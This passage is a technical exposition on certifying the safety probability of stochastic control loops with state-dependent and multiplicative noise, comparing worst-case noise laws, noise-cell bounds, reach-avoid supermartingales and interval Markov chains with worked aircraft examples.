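If the certificate is convex and the noise is Gaussian, one can replace the state-dependent noise by a fixed worst-case law. Let $m$ be the mean of the next state from a safe state $x$, and let $\Sigma(x)$ be the covariance of the noise there. Suppose that $\Sigma(x) \preceq \bar\Sigma$ at every safe state, meaning that the fixed covariance $\bar\Sigma$ has at least as much variance in every direction of the state space, or equivalently that $\bar\Sigma - \Sigma(x)$ has no negative eigenvalue.

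Draw $W$ from the actual noise, with covariance $\Sigma(x)$, and draw $V$ independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\bar\Sigma - \Sigma(x)$. The sum $W + V$ is Gaussian with covariance $\bar\Sigma$, so the worst-case noise is the actual noise plus some extra. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Applied to $V$ with $W$ held fixed, and then averaged over $W$, it gives

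$$\mathbb{E}[B(m + W + V)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[B(m + W)].$$

If the left side is at most $B(x) + \beta$, so is the right side. The values of $\eta$ and $\beta$ computed for the noisier loop are therefore valid for the actual one.

The Gaussian assumption is unnecessary when only the size of the noise changes. Let the noise be $s\,w$, where $w$ has mean zero and any distribution. The average of $B(m + s\,w)$ is then a convex function of $s$ with its minimum at $s = 0$, so it can't fall as $s$ grows.

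A diagonal $\bar\Sigma$ built from the largest variance of each state variable may not satisfy the condition when the disturbances are correlated. Suppose a gust disturbs two state variables by the same random amount with variance 1. An engineer using a tool that takes only diagonal covariances might enter 1 and 1. The tool would then treat the disturbances as independent and compute a variance of 2 for their sum, but the true variance is 4. For a certificate that contains the square of the sum, the tool would therefore halve the noise term. A diagonal bound with equal entries needs 2 and 2 to cover this gust. With $n$ state variables, multiplying every variance by $n$ is always enough, and no smaller factor works for perfectly correlated noise of equal size if the entries are equal.

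A fixed worst-case law also overestimates noise that changes direction. Drag acts along the line of flight, so the gust noise in an aircraft's velocity does too. A fixed covariance has to cover every direction the aircraft might fly, and the smallest one that does so has the full variance along all three axes. This triples the noise term of a certificate that weighs the axes equally.

The two laws must also have the same mean. In their wheeled-robot example, Mazouz and colleagues add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to represent the error from computing the motion in 0.01-second steps. That error isn't random, and it depends on the state and the input. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², the position error is 0.0001 m, a hundredth of the noise's standard deviation. For $B = y^2$ at $y = 1$, a shift of 0.0001 raises $B$ by 0.0002, but the noise raises its average by only 0.0001.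 So noise can fail to cover an error even when its standard deviation is a hundred times larger. This leaves the step from the discrete-time model to the continuous-time robot unproved, though it doesn't refute the 0.998 that they certify for that model.

The replacement is safe for the quadratic certificates of the previous section, because a quadratic that is never negative is always convex. Polynomials of higher degree need a convexity check. In a proof about controller design, Mazouz and colleagues treat every certificate that comes out of a sum-of-squares program as convex, which is false in general. The polynomial $(x^2-1)^2$ is a square, yet it has a local maximum at $x = 0$. If the next state has mean 0, the polynomial's expected value is 1 without noise and 2/3 when the noise variance is 1/3. An engineer can add convexity to the program as a further sum-of-squares constraint, but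 that narrows the search. The states where a convex $B$ is below 1 form a convex set, which can't surround an obstacle in the middle of a room.

### The price on the aircraft

Take the loop from the previous section, which holds the speed near 20 m/s and counts 12 m/s or less and 28 m/s or more as unsafe. The noise is largest at the upper limit, where its standard deviation is $0.04 \times 28 = 1.12$ m/s. With that value at every speed and $B = e^2/64$, where $e$ is the speed error,

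$$\beta = \max_e \frac{0.81e^2 + 1.2544 - e^2}{64} = \frac{1.2544}{64} = 0.0196.$$

With the fixed worst-case law, the certificate proves a safety probability of 60.8 per cent over 20 steps, compared with 79.8 per cent under the exact treatment. The bound becomes vacuous after 51 steps instead of 99.

The loss arises because the worst-case law overstates the noise where the expectation condition is tightest. This is near 20 m/s, where the worst-case law has about twice the actual variance. At 28 m/s the actual noise is as large as the worst-case law assumes, but there the controller lowers $B$ by 0.19 per step, nearly ten times what the noise adds. A wider safe set increases the loss. If the safe speeds ran from 8 to 32 m/s, the same calculation would certify 77.2 per cent against an exact 91.0, and the proven bound on the failure risk would be 2.5 times the exact risk, up from 1.9.

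A better certificate can make up for the loss. The convex sixth-degree polynomial from the previous section proves 86.5 per cent under the worst-case law, more than the quadratic proves with the exact noise. With the exact noise, the polynomial proves 95.1 per cent. An engineer with limited time may do better by improving $B$ first, as long as $B$ stays convex.

### Where the replacement fails

Many of the certificates that give the best bounds are not convex. Mazouz and colleagues prove that the ideal value of $B$ on the unsafe set is exactly 1. But a convex function that is bounded above on the whole state space must be constant, because otherwise it would grow without limit in some direction. Capping a nonconstant certificate at 1 therefore makes it nonconvex, so the proof that relies on convexity no longer applies. The same is true of the upper bound $M$ in the method for unknown noise.

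Both the proof and the conclusion fail for these functions. Suppose that in some safe state the network mistakenly sends the mean of the next state 0.2 beyond the limit. The noise in that state has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the largest standard deviation anywhere is 0.4. The loop crosses the limit with probability 0.977 under the actual noise but only 0.691 under the "worst case" of 0.4, because the wider noise more often puts the next state back on the safe side.

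Let $B$ be 1 beyond the limit and 0 before it, let the loop start in this state, and suppose that under the fixed law no other safe state has a higher crossing probability. The tool finds $\eta = 0$ and $\beta = 0.691$ and certifies that the loop stays safe for one step with probability at least 0.309. The true probability is 0.023, so the certificate is unsound, and it fails at a controller error, which the verification was meant to catch.

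Larger noise can lower the average of the capped certificate even when the mean stays inside the limit. If the aircraft's quadratic is capped at 1 and a weaker controller leaves the next mean error at 7.9 m/s, just inside the limit of 8, the average is 0.973 with a noise of 0.1 m/s and 0.896 with a noise of 1 m/s.

With neural certificates, a wider law can also make the computed expectation lower than the true one. Mathiesen and colleagues stop the process when it leaves the bounded region they examine, and set $B$ to 0 outside it so that the noise values to be checked form a bounded set. A wider law moves more probability outside the region, where $B$ counts as 0.

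All these cases show that a quieter loop is not necessarily safer than a noisier one. Jensen's inequality does not imply that it is, because it compares the averages of one convex function. With multiplicative noise, a larger random factor can even lower the long-run risk.

### Repairs

One repair keeps the idea of a worst case but stops assuming that the largest noise is the worst. The verifier collects every covariance that can occur in the safe set, or any larger collection $\mathcal{S}$ that contains them, and checks

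$$\max_{\Sigma \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[B(m + \Sigma^{1/2}\zeta)\bigr] \le B(x) + \beta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. The actual covariance is among the candidates, so the result is valid for any $B$. In the example with the faulty controller, the maximum is the correct 0.977, at the smallest noise.

Checking only the smallest and largest noise levels isn't enough, because the expected value of $B$ can peak between them. Suppose that $B$ is 1 on an interval between distances 1 and 2 from the mean, on one side, and 0 elsewhere. With Gaussian noise, the next state lands in the interval with probability 0.023 if the standard deviation is 0.5, 0.161 if it is about 1.47, and 0.076 if it is 5. In general, for an interval from distance $a$ to distance $b$ on one side of the mean, the peak is at $\sigma^2 = (b^2 - a^2)/(2\ln(b/a))$. This formula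 covers only one interval and one state variable. For a neural certificate in several dimensions, the maximisation is itself a hard problem.

A second repair gives each region of the safe set its own noise bound $\bar\Sigma$. The bound can vary because the expectation condition applies to each state separately. If $B$ is convex, the Jensen argument works region by region. For the aircraft with the quadratic certificate, four regions of 4 m/s each raise the safety bound from 60.8 to 71.2 per cent. Eight regions give 75.8 and sixteen give 78.0, close to the exact 79.8. The engineer has to justify sixteen numbers instead of one, though only the noise just above 20 m/s affects the result.

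If $B$ isn't convex, the verifier can bound probabilities instead of covariances, as the piecewise-constant method does. For each pair of regions $i$ and $j$, it needs lower and upper bounds on the probability of moving from any state in $i$ to somewhere in $j$ in one step. These bounds can account for how both the mean and the noise vary within region $i$. The expectation condition must then hold for every set of probabilities within the bounds that adds up to 1. To find the worst set, the verifier starts with all the lower bounds and gives the remaining probability to the regions with the highest values of $B$ first, up to their upper bounds. The worst case therefore depends on the certificate, and using a single covariance was wrong because it left out this dependence.

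Mazouz and colleagues find the best values with a linear program and also give two faster iterative methods. On a two-dimensional system with obstacles inside the safe set, they certify a safety probability of 0.929 over ten steps using 5,890 regions, compared with 0.075 for a polynomial of degree 30. Computation time rises steeply with dimension. For an eight-dimensional quadrotor model, the fastest method took about eleven hours on 128,000 regions and certified 0.560, while simulation suggests about 0.95. Noise that varies within a region would widen the probability limits and require still more regions.

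StochasticBarrier.jl may be closer to supporting state-dependent noise than its documentation suggests. Its linear programs take only the probability bounds as input, and the toolbox can load these from a file. An engineer who computed the bounds for state-dependent noise could probably reuse the optimiser, although Mazouz and colleagues don't describe doing so.

The remaining option is to give up the distribution and treat the disturbance as an adversary that can choose any value within fixed bounds. The proof then covers every sequence of gusts within those bounds, including gusts that persist from step to step, without assuming independence, but it gives a yes-or-no answer instead of a probability. For the aircraft, the speed stays below 28 m/s forever if every gust is weaker than 1.43 m/s (0.71 standard deviations), but gusts exceed that in nearly half of all steps. If the adversary can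 use gusts of up to four standard deviations, it can push the speed past the limit on the third step.

A mixture of the two can work better. In one test, Mathiesen and colleagues model a car that meets a side wind on part of a straight road. The wind adds a lateral acceleration that may take any value between 0.0913 and 0.364 m/s², and constant Gaussian noise represents the remaining uncertainty. With 150 regions, they report a 0.995 probability that the car stays on the road for ten steps, subject to the doubt about $\varepsilon$. That probability covers only the Gaussian noise, and the certificate gives no guarantee for gusts stronger than the assumed range.

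## The case for bounding the noise numerically, cell by cell

For the car in a side wind, Mathiesen and colleagues assumed only a range for the wind and a Gaussian distribution for everything else. A verifier can also combine both treatments for a single disturbance. It divides the range of possible gusts into small cells, computes each cell's probability from the gust's distribution, and treats the gust within a cell as an unknown number between two limits. The noise becomes another input with a known range, like the state and the network's output, and bound propagation handles all of them together. The verifier still needs a formula for the next state and a distribution for the noise $w$, but the noise can enter that formula anywhere, the certificate need not be convex, and the method requires no moment calculations.

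### The gust as one more input

Suppose the aircraft flies at between 20 and 21 m/s and meets a headwind gust of between 2 and 3 m/s. The airflow is then between 22 and 24 m/s, so drag slows the aircraft by between 9.68 and 11.52 m/s². With the controller that multiplies the speed error by 0.9 at each step, thrust adds between 8.00 and 8.62 m/s². After half a second, the speed must lie between 18.24 and 20.47 m/s. This range already accounts for the squared gust, because the calculation squares the whole airflow without splitting it into a multiplicative and an additive term.

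The true range is narrower, from 18.71 to 20.02 m/s. The interval calculation lets thrust and speed vary independently, although thrust depends on speed. Smaller cells reduce this overestimate.

With gusts of standard deviation 2 m/s, this cell has a probability of about 0.092. If $C_1, C_2, \dots$ are noise cells that together cover all possible gusts, then for any state $x$

$$\mathbb{E}[B(f(x,\pi(x),w))] \;\le\; \sum_i \Pr[w \in C_i]\;\sup_{w \in C_i} B(f(x,\pi(x),w)).$$

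The inequality replaces $B$ in each cell by its largest value there. It holds for every $B$ and every $f$. Because it uses the actual noise at each state, it avoids the problem with a fixed worst-case law, where a larger assumed noise could hide a controller error.

The cell bound is somewhat loose, but it tightens as the cells shrink. For the aircraft at its target speed of 20 m/s, we use the quadratic certificate $B = e^2/64$, capped at 1. Without the small squared gust term, the next error is 0.8 times a standard normal variable, and the exact average of $B$ is 0.0100. The table gives the cell bound, which uses one extra cell for all gusts beyond four standard deviations and sets $B$ to 1 there.

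| Width of a cell, in standard deviations | Cells up to four standard deviations | Bound on the average of $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.0220 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.0150 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 0.0109 |

The excess is roughly proportional to the width of the cells. With state-dependent noise, the same cell of gusts covers a wider range of next speeds when the aircraft flies faster, so a fixed partition is coarsest where the noise is largest. The amount of computation is a more serious limit, because with three independent gust components and 80 cells for each, the verifier has to evaluate 512,000 cells at every state it checks.

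Mathiesen and colleagues used such cells for their neural certificates under additive noise. The methods below keep the general $f(x, u, w)$ throughout.

### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, train a controller and a certificate together, both as neural networks. They ask for more than safety. The state must reach a target set, without entering the unsafe set first, with probability at least $p$, and there is no deadline. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, is a continuous function $V$ with four properties:

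1. $V(x) \ge 0$ for every state;
2. $V(x) \le 1$ for every initial state;
3. $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ for every unsafe state;
4. for some $\varepsilon > 0$, $\mathbb{E}[V(f(x,\pi(x),w))] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$ at every state outside the target where $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

Multiplying $V$ by $1-p$ gives nearly the certificate of the earlier sections, with initial level $\eta = 1-p$ and no allowance $\beta$, except that $V$ must fall by a fixed amount on average everywhere outside the target. Because the process stops when it reaches the target, Kushner's result ruling out supermartingales under noise that never vanishes doesn't apply.

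We stop the process when it reaches the target or when $V$ reaches $1/(1-p)$. Until then $V$ falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average, and it can't fall below zero, so the expected number of steps is at most $V(x_0)/\varepsilon$, where $x_0$ is the initial state. The process therefore stops with probability one. Since $V$ starts at 1 or less, it reaches $1/(1-p)$ with probability at most $1-p$, by Ville's inequality. Otherwise the process stops at the target. The proof doesn't depend on how $w$ enters $f$.

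A verifier can't check the fourth property at every state, so Žikelić and colleagues check a stricter one at the points of a grid. They rely on Lipschitz constants. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most by which its output can change per unit of change in its input. Let $L_V$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the constants of the certificate, the dynamics and the controller, and let every state lie within a distance $\tau$, the mesh, of some grid point $\tilde x$. Moving from $\tilde x$ to a neighbour $x$ raises the expected next value by at most $\tau L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1)$ and lowers $V$ itself by at most $\tau L_V$. It is therefore enough that at every relevant grid point

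$$\mathbb{E}[V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),w))] < V(\tilde x) - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\bigl(L_f(L_\pi+1)+1\bigr).$$

The noise cells supply an upper bound on the average on the left side.

The main text multiplies the bound for each cell by the cell's probability, as in the formula above, but the appendix prints the volume of the largest cell in place of the probability. The two agree only when the noise is uniform on a region of volume 1, as it is after a standard change of variables when $w$ is unbounded and its components are independent. For noise spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1, the volumes would add up to 0.1, and the computed upper bound could be ten times too small. An engineer who implements the method should therefore use the probabilities.

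A learner adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the four properties at sampled states. The verifier then either proves the properties or returns states where its check fails, which the learner adds to its training data before training again. Within three hours per problem, this procedure certified reach-avoid probabilities of 93.3 per cent for a two-dimensional linear system with limited control, 92.1 per cent for an inverted pendulum and 90.4 per cent for a vehicle that avoids two obstacles. An older certificate, which proves only that the system reaches its target and has its safety bound derived afterwards, gave 83.4 per cent for the first problem, 47.9 per cent for the second and no bound for the third.

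In a second experiment, the researchers started from poorly trained controllers. With the controllers fixed, they found no certificate for any of the three systems. When they let the learner change the controllers too, they certified 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for the obstacle problem, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

All three systems have additive noise. In the linear system it is at most 0.01 in one coordinate and 0.005 in the other, while the state ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. The obstacle problem comes closest to state dependence, because the effect of the control input changes near the obstacles, but the noise term is still 0.05 times a variable with a fixed distribution. Žikelić and colleagues proved their theorem for noise that enters the system in any way, but tested it only on additive noise, the simplest case.

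### Taking the logarithm

This method needs a lot of computation to certify high probabilities. If $p$ is 0.999999, $V$ must rise from 1 on the initial states to a million on the unsafe ones. If the two sets are a distance of 1 apart, $L_V$ is at least 999,999, so the mesh must be correspondingly fine.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, avoid most of this climb by training a network to represent the logarithm of the certificate. With $V$ now standing for the logarithm, the conditions are $V \le 0$ on initial states, $V \ge \log\frac{1}{1-p}$ on unsafe states, and

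$$\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp V(f(x,\pi(x),w))\bigr] \le V(x) - \varepsilon$$

wherever the original version required a decrease. The exponential of such a $V$ is a reach-avoid supermartingale, so the same guarantee follows. For $p = 0.999999$ the climb is now 13.8 instead of 999,999. In return, the decrease becomes harder to achieve for a given $V$, because the logarithm of an average exponential is never smaller than the plain average.

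The condition makes $\exp V$ fall on average by a fixed factor instead of a fixed amount. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) also use a decrease by a factor in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*. They show that it is equivalent to the original condition and derive a tighter probability bound from it. They call the resulting functions multiplicative supermartingales, where "multiplicative" refers to the decrease of the certificate and not to the noise.

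On the grid, a neighbour's next value of $V$ is at most $\tau K$ higher for each gust, with $K = L_V L_f(L_\pi+1)$. This multiplies the average exponential by at most $e^{\tau K}$, so the check is

$$\log \mathbb{E}\bigl[\exp V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),w))\bigr] < V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde x) - \tau K,$$

where $V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde x)$ is a lower bound on $V$ over the whole grid cell, from bound propagation. That lower bound replaces the extra $L_V$ in the constant of Žikelić and colleagues. In an example with $p = 0.9999$, Badings and colleagues find that the new check allows a mesh more than 60 times coarser in each dimension than a direct check of $\exp V$.

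They also tighten the Lipschitz constants of the networks. The usual method multiplies the constants of the layers, which ignores that a large weight in one layer may feed a small weight in the next. For a small example network, this product is 10. Weighting the neurons by their effect on later layers lowers the bound to 6, and adding a bound that uses the shape of the activation function lowers it to 4, the network's true constant.

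With both improvements, the method certified a probability of 0.999999 on four two-dimensional problems in about 40 to 175 seconds on average. The paper's own version of the earlier method reached only 0.999 on the easiest problem and 0.8 on two others, and did not solve the fourth. The improved method also certified 0.999999 on a three-dimensional linear system, in under eight minutes, and 0.9999 on a planar robot. On a four-dimensional problem, it succeeded in five of ten runs and took up to 90 minutes.

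Three of the four two-dimensional problems come from Žikelić and colleagues, and the fourth is a harder layout of their linear problem. All four have additive noise, so the experiments that show the improvement from 0.8 to 0.999999 don't test state-dependent noise.

### One constant for every gust

Multiplicative noise puts pressure on the constant $L_f$. Take a scalar loop from the same family as before,

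$$x' = x\,(0.9 + 0.3\,w),$$

with $w$ standard normal. Two states that differ by 1 lead to next states that differ by $|0.9 + 0.3w|$, so the difference grows with the gust. Under additive noise this problem doesn't arise, since the same gust shifts both next states equally.

Badings and colleagues need a single $L_f$ that holds for every possible $w$, and they assume that the set of noise values is closed and bounded. Truncating $w$ at four standard deviations gives $L_f = 0.9 + 0.3 \times 4 = 2.1$. Žikelić and colleagues allow unbounded noise in the expectation but also assume that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous. The product of $x$ and a Gaussian variable has no finite Lipschitz constant, so their grid check doesn't cover this loop either unless $w$ is truncated.

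The largest gust doesn't have to set the constant in the original certificate. The first line of the proof by Žikelić and colleagues keeps the distance between the two next states inside the average over $w$, and only a later line replaces that distance with a fixed constant. Stopping at the first line leaves the average of $|0.9+0.3w|$. A quick estimate, 0.9 plus 0.3 times the average of $|w|$, gives 1.14, while the exact average is 0.90.

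The number of grid points grows with the cube of $K$ in three dimensions, so the saving is considerable. The table is for the loop applied to each of three coordinates, with no separate controller and with 100 cells for the cut noise. The last column uses the constant of Žikelić and colleagues, which also contains the extra $L_V$.

| Treatment of $w$ | $L_f$ | Cells with $K = L_V L_f$ | Cells with $K = L_V(L_f+1)$ |
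|---|---|---|---|
| Largest value, cut at four standard deviations | 2.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Average, quick estimate | 1.14 | 16 | 33 |
| Average, exact | 0.90 | 8 | 23 |

Even the quick estimate thus needs only about a sixth as many cells if only $L_f$ matters, and a third as many if $V$ must also allow for the distance to the grid point. Replacing $V(\tilde x)$ with a bound over the cell, as Badings and colleagues do, should give a saving between those in the two columns.

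The gain from bounding the noise numerically in each cell depends on the strength of the multiplicative noise. For the aircraft near its target speed, the corresponding factor is $0.9 + 0.04\zeta$, with $\zeta$ standard normal. The factor averages 0.90 and is 1.06 at four standard deviations, so the gain hardly justifies the extra work.

The averaged constant doesn't work for the logarithmic certificate, where the Lipschitz term is inside the exponential. A factor $e^{\tau K}$ can be factored out of the average only if $K$ is the same for every gust. Replacing $K$ with its average would be unsound, since the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The gusts that stretch distances most may also lead to high values of $V$, and the exponential gives those gusts extra weight.

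The noise cells offer a repair for both versions. Let $L_i$ be the largest Lipschitz constant of the closed loop (the map from $x$ to $f(x,\pi(x),w)$) for gusts in cell $C_i$. The check for the logarithmic certificate becomes

$$\log \sum_i \Pr[w\in C_i]\,\exp\Bigl(\sup_{w\in C_i} V(f(\tilde x,\pi(\tilde x),w)) + \tau L_V L_i\Bigr) < V_{\mathrm{LB}}(\tilde x).$$

This is valid because the bound on the neighbour's next value holds cell by cell, before any averaging. With $V = 2|x|$ and $\tilde x = 1$ in the scalar loop, the exponential weights shift the average gust from 0 to 0.6, and the effective constant is about 1.08 instead of 0.90. That is still close to half of 2.1. (At larger $|x|$ this particular $V$ fails under Gaussian noise for a different reason, the growth of the exponential itself.)

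A verifier could also drop the Lipschitz constants and propagate each pair of state cell and noise cell through the loop, as in the aircraft calculation above. Badings and colleagues mention this approach but didn't use it because it requires piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics.

### Gusts beyond the cut

Cutting a Gaussian at four standard deviations leaves out a probability of 0.000063 per step. The chance of at least one noise value beyond the cut is about 6 per cent over 1,000 steps and 47 per cent over 10,000. Given unlimited time, such a value occurs with probability one, so an infinite-horizon certificate for the cut noise gives no infinite-horizon guarantee for the original Gaussian. The omitted probability also matters over short horizons when the certified probability is high. A certified probability of 0.999999 allows a total failure probability of at most 0.000001, and the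 cut leaves out 63 times that in a single step.

For a finite number of steps $N$, the engineer can subtract $0.000063\,N$ from the certified probability. A reach-avoid certificate allows a similar correction even without a deadline, because the process ends after an expected number of steps of at most $1/\varepsilon$. The chance that a gust beyond the cut comes first is therefore at most $0.000063/\varepsilon$, or 0.0063 when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. This correction requires knowing the value of $\varepsilon$, while the theorems require only that it is positive. Pure safety without a target has no such end, so the correction grows without limit.

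A better remedy is to keep the tail as one more cell. Both proofs stop the process when the certificate reaches $1/(1-p)$, so the certificate can be capped at that value. If everything outside the examined region counts as unsafe, the cap bounds the certificate's next value after any gust, however large. The cell beyond the cut adds at most $0.000063/(1-p)$ to the expected next value of the original certificate. This is 0.0006 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.006 for $p = 0.99$, which a reasonable decrease can offset. For $p = 0.999999$ it is 63, and the check fails at every state where the certificate is 63 or less, including all initial states.

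A wider cut solves that. Beyond six standard deviations the omitted probability is about 0.000000002, and the tail cell adds 0.002 even for $p = 0.999999$. But the wider cut raises the scalar loop's single constant $L_f$ from 2.1 to 2.7, so a three-dimensional grid needs about twice as many cells. With a separate constant for each noise cell, the wider cut requires only a few more noise cells, because such rare gusts hardly affect the average.

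None of this is necessary when the noise really is bounded. The triangular noise in the tests of Žikelić and colleagues never exceeds its limits, so a bounded noise space is part of the model. For wind, cutting off the noise at a limit is an assumption about the weather, though the Gaussian tail is also an extrapolation from ordinary gusts.

### Transition probabilities between regions

Noise cells can also bound the probability of moving from one region of the state space to another. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (Skovbekk, Laurenti and colleagues, 2023) uses them to build an interval Markov chain. This is a finite model whose states are regions and whose one-step transition probabilities are known only to within lower and upper limits. Taking the worst probabilities within those limits gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, as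 with the piecewise-constant certificates.

Let $q$ be the present region, $q'$ a possible next region and $c$ a noise cell. The image of the pair $(q, c)$ is the set of next states reachable from any state in $q$ under any gust in $c$. The lower bound on the transition probability is the total probability of the cells whose image lies entirely inside $q'$. The upper bound is the total probability of the cells whose image touches $q'$. Both bounds hold for any partition of the noise, although a poor one may give the useless interval from 0 to 1.

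When a larger gust always moves the next state in the same direction, a few cells are enough. For each state variable, three noise intervals give the best limits that this construction allows. Skovbekk and colleagues work them out for multiplicative noise of the form $x' = f(x)\,w$ with positive $w$. If $q'$ runs from $A$ to $B$ and the noise-free values $f(x)$ run from $C$ to $D$, all of them positive, then

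- the lower limit counts gusts between $A/C$ and $B/D$;
- the upper limit counts gusts between $A/D$ and $B/C$.

Suppose the target region is $[1,2]$, the noise-free image is $[1.2, 1.5]$, and the noise factor $w$ is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. Every value in the image stays inside the target exactly when $w$ is in $[0.833, 1.333]$, so the transition probability is at least 0.5. At least one value lands in the target exactly when $w$ is in $[0.667, 1.667]$, so the probability is at most 0.833.

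The true probability varies less, from 0.667 to 0.75 over the states in the region. The method loses precision because it requires one set of gusts to work for all states at once. Splitting the image at 1.35 gives the limits 0.648 and 0.759 for the lower half, and 0.593 and 0.815 for the upper half. The lower limit is positive only if $D/C$ is smaller than $B/A$, so under multiplicative noise the regions should grow in proportion to the size of the state. Regions of equal width would be needlessly fine far from zero or too coarse near it.

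Unlike the tests of the two supermartingale methods described above, the evaluations by Skovbekk and colleagues include nonlinear systems with multiplicative noise. Their model has no separate control input, but a neural feedback loop fits it if bound propagation supplies the range of the network's output on each region. Any looseness in that range also widens the image $[C, D]$. The method can also estimate the probability of a noise cell from samples, but the guarantee is then statistical. The final result can be tightened without splitting regions, by grouping regions and returning to the continuous dynamics.

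An engineer could also pass these limits to the linear program of Mazouz and colleagues, which needs no Lipschitz constant. The choice between a certificate and the chain depends partly on the time horizon. Žikelić and colleagues point out that finite models accumulate approximation error at every step, so the number of regions has to grow with the horizon. A certificate also adds its allowance $\beta$ at every step, unless it is a reach-avoid supermartingale, which has no such allowance.

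The formulas for the best partition assume that each noise component affects only one state variable and that the components are uncorrelated. A gust that changes an aircraft's speed and pitch at once breaks both assumptions. The general inequalities still apply, but the engineer has to choose cells for the gust itself and track each cell's effect on all the state variables together.

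## Which certificate functions work when the noise grows with the state

Noise cells can bound the average of any certificate, but a certificate of the wrong shape still gives a poor bound. For the aircraft, moving from a quadratic to a sixth-degree polynomial raised the certified safety probability from 79.8 to 95.1 per cent. When the noise grows strongly with the state, the same move can ruin a certificate. The one-dimensional loop from the previous section shows this. Written with a general noise strength $\sigma$ in place of 0.3, it is

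$$x' = (a + \sigma w)\,x, \qquad a = 0.9,$$

with $w$ standard normal.

### Growth factors

A natural certificate for this loop is a power of the distance from zero, $|x|^p$, divided by its value at the safety limit. Since $x'$ is $x$ times a random factor,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[|x'|^p \mid x\bigr] = h(p)\,|x|^p, \qquad h(p) = \mathbb{E}\,|a+\sigma w|^p.$$

The growth factor $h(p)$ does not depend on $x$. If $h(p) \le 1$, the expectation condition holds with $\beta = 0$. The factor equals $a^2+\sigma^2$ for $p=2$ and $a^4 + 6a^2\sigma^2 + 3\sigma^4$ for $p=4$.

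| Power $p$ | Growth factor, $\sigma = 0.3$ | Growth factor, $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.914 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 1.060 |
| 3 | 0.972 | 1.407 |
| 4 | 1.118 | 2.059 |
| 6 | 1.723 | 5.504 |

Suppose that states with $|x| \ge 10$ are unsafe and the loop starts at $x = 1$. With $\sigma = 0.3$, the quadratic $x^2/100$ proves that the probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most 0.01. The quartic $x^4/10{,}000$ starts lower, at 0.0001, but its expected value can rise by 0.118 per step near the limit, so $\beta = 0.118$ and the bound exceeds 1 from the ninth step. High powers react too strongly to rare gusts, since a gust of three standard deviations multiplies the state by 1.8 and its fourth power by 10.5.

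A higher degree can worsen the bound when an engineer fixes the quartic shape in advance. But a sum-of-squares program that searches all polynomials up to degree four can still return the quadratic, so its best bound can't get worse, apart from solver error.

A power that grows in expectation is also useful over a short horizon. Santoyo and colleagues allow an extra factor in the expectation condition only if it makes the condition stricter. Chen and colleagues also allow a factor that lets $B$ grow, as long as the final bound includes the accumulated growth. Under their condition, the quartic bounds the failure probability over $N$ steps by $0.0001 \times 1.118^N$, which is 0.0003 after 10 steps and 0.026 after 50. This bound is tighter than the quadratic's for about 40 steps.

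With $\sigma = 0.5$ even the average of the quadratic $x^2$ grows, because a few paths are multiplied by a run of large factors and dominate the average. Typical paths still shrink. Each step adds $\log|a+\sigma w|$ to $\log|x|$, and this term averages about $-0.31$, so $\log|x|$ typically falls by about 31 over 100 steps.

A smaller power gives those paths less weight. For small $p$, $h(p)$ is approximately $1 + p\,\mathbb{E}\log|a+\sigma w|$, which is below 1 whenever the mean logarithm is negative, so every such loop has some power that works. In this example, $|x|$ works, with a growth factor of 0.914.

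If the state starts at 1 and the limit is 10, the certificate $|x|^p$ bounds the failure probability by $10^{-p}$, so the best choice is the largest $p$ with $h(p) \le 1$. This is the positive solution of $h(p) = 1$, called the critical exponent $p^*$. It is about 3.2 for $\sigma = 0.3$ and about 1.7 for $\sigma = 0.5$. With the larger noise, $|x|$ gives a bound of 0.1 and $|x|^{1.7}$ gives 0.02.

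A polynomial can't have either shape, because every nonconstant nonnegative polynomial has an even leading power, and all even powers grow when $\sigma = 0.5$. A neural certificate can represent $|x|$ exactly with two rectified linear units. In the logarithmic form of Badings and colleagues, the right function is $p\log|x|$ plus a constant, which grows far more slowly than a linear function.

How much this matters depends on the strength of the noise. For the aircraft near its target speed, the random factor is $0.9 + 0.04\zeta$ and the critical exponent is about 130, far above the degree of any polynomial a solver could handle.

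### Heavy tails from Gaussian noise

Real loops also have some noise that doesn't vanish at zero. Add a small independent term, so that

$$x' = (a+\sigma w)\,x + s\,v,$$

with $v$ standard normal. The state no longer dies out but settles into a long-run distribution. Harry Kesten's theorem describes its tail. As Rhee, Ryu and Seo (2025), in *Exit Time Analysis For Kesten's Stochastic Recurrence Equations*, set it out, the probability of finding the state beyond a distance $z$ falls like $z^{-p^*}$, a power law, even when all the noise terms are Gaussian.

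The power law comes from runs of large factors. The probability of $n$ large factors in a row falls geometrically with $n$, while the state they produce grows geometrically. Each doubling of the distance therefore reduces the probability of reaching it by about the same ratio. Under purely additive Gaussian noise, the probability falls by a larger ratio with each further unit of distance.

The theorem requires the factor to exceed 1 in absolute value only some of the time, so bounded noise can produce the same tail. *The Intrinsic Instability of Financial Markets* (2015) gives the version for a single state variable, in which the loop approaches the same distribution from any starting state. It also covers the case where the added term has a heavier power-law tail, which then sets the exponent.

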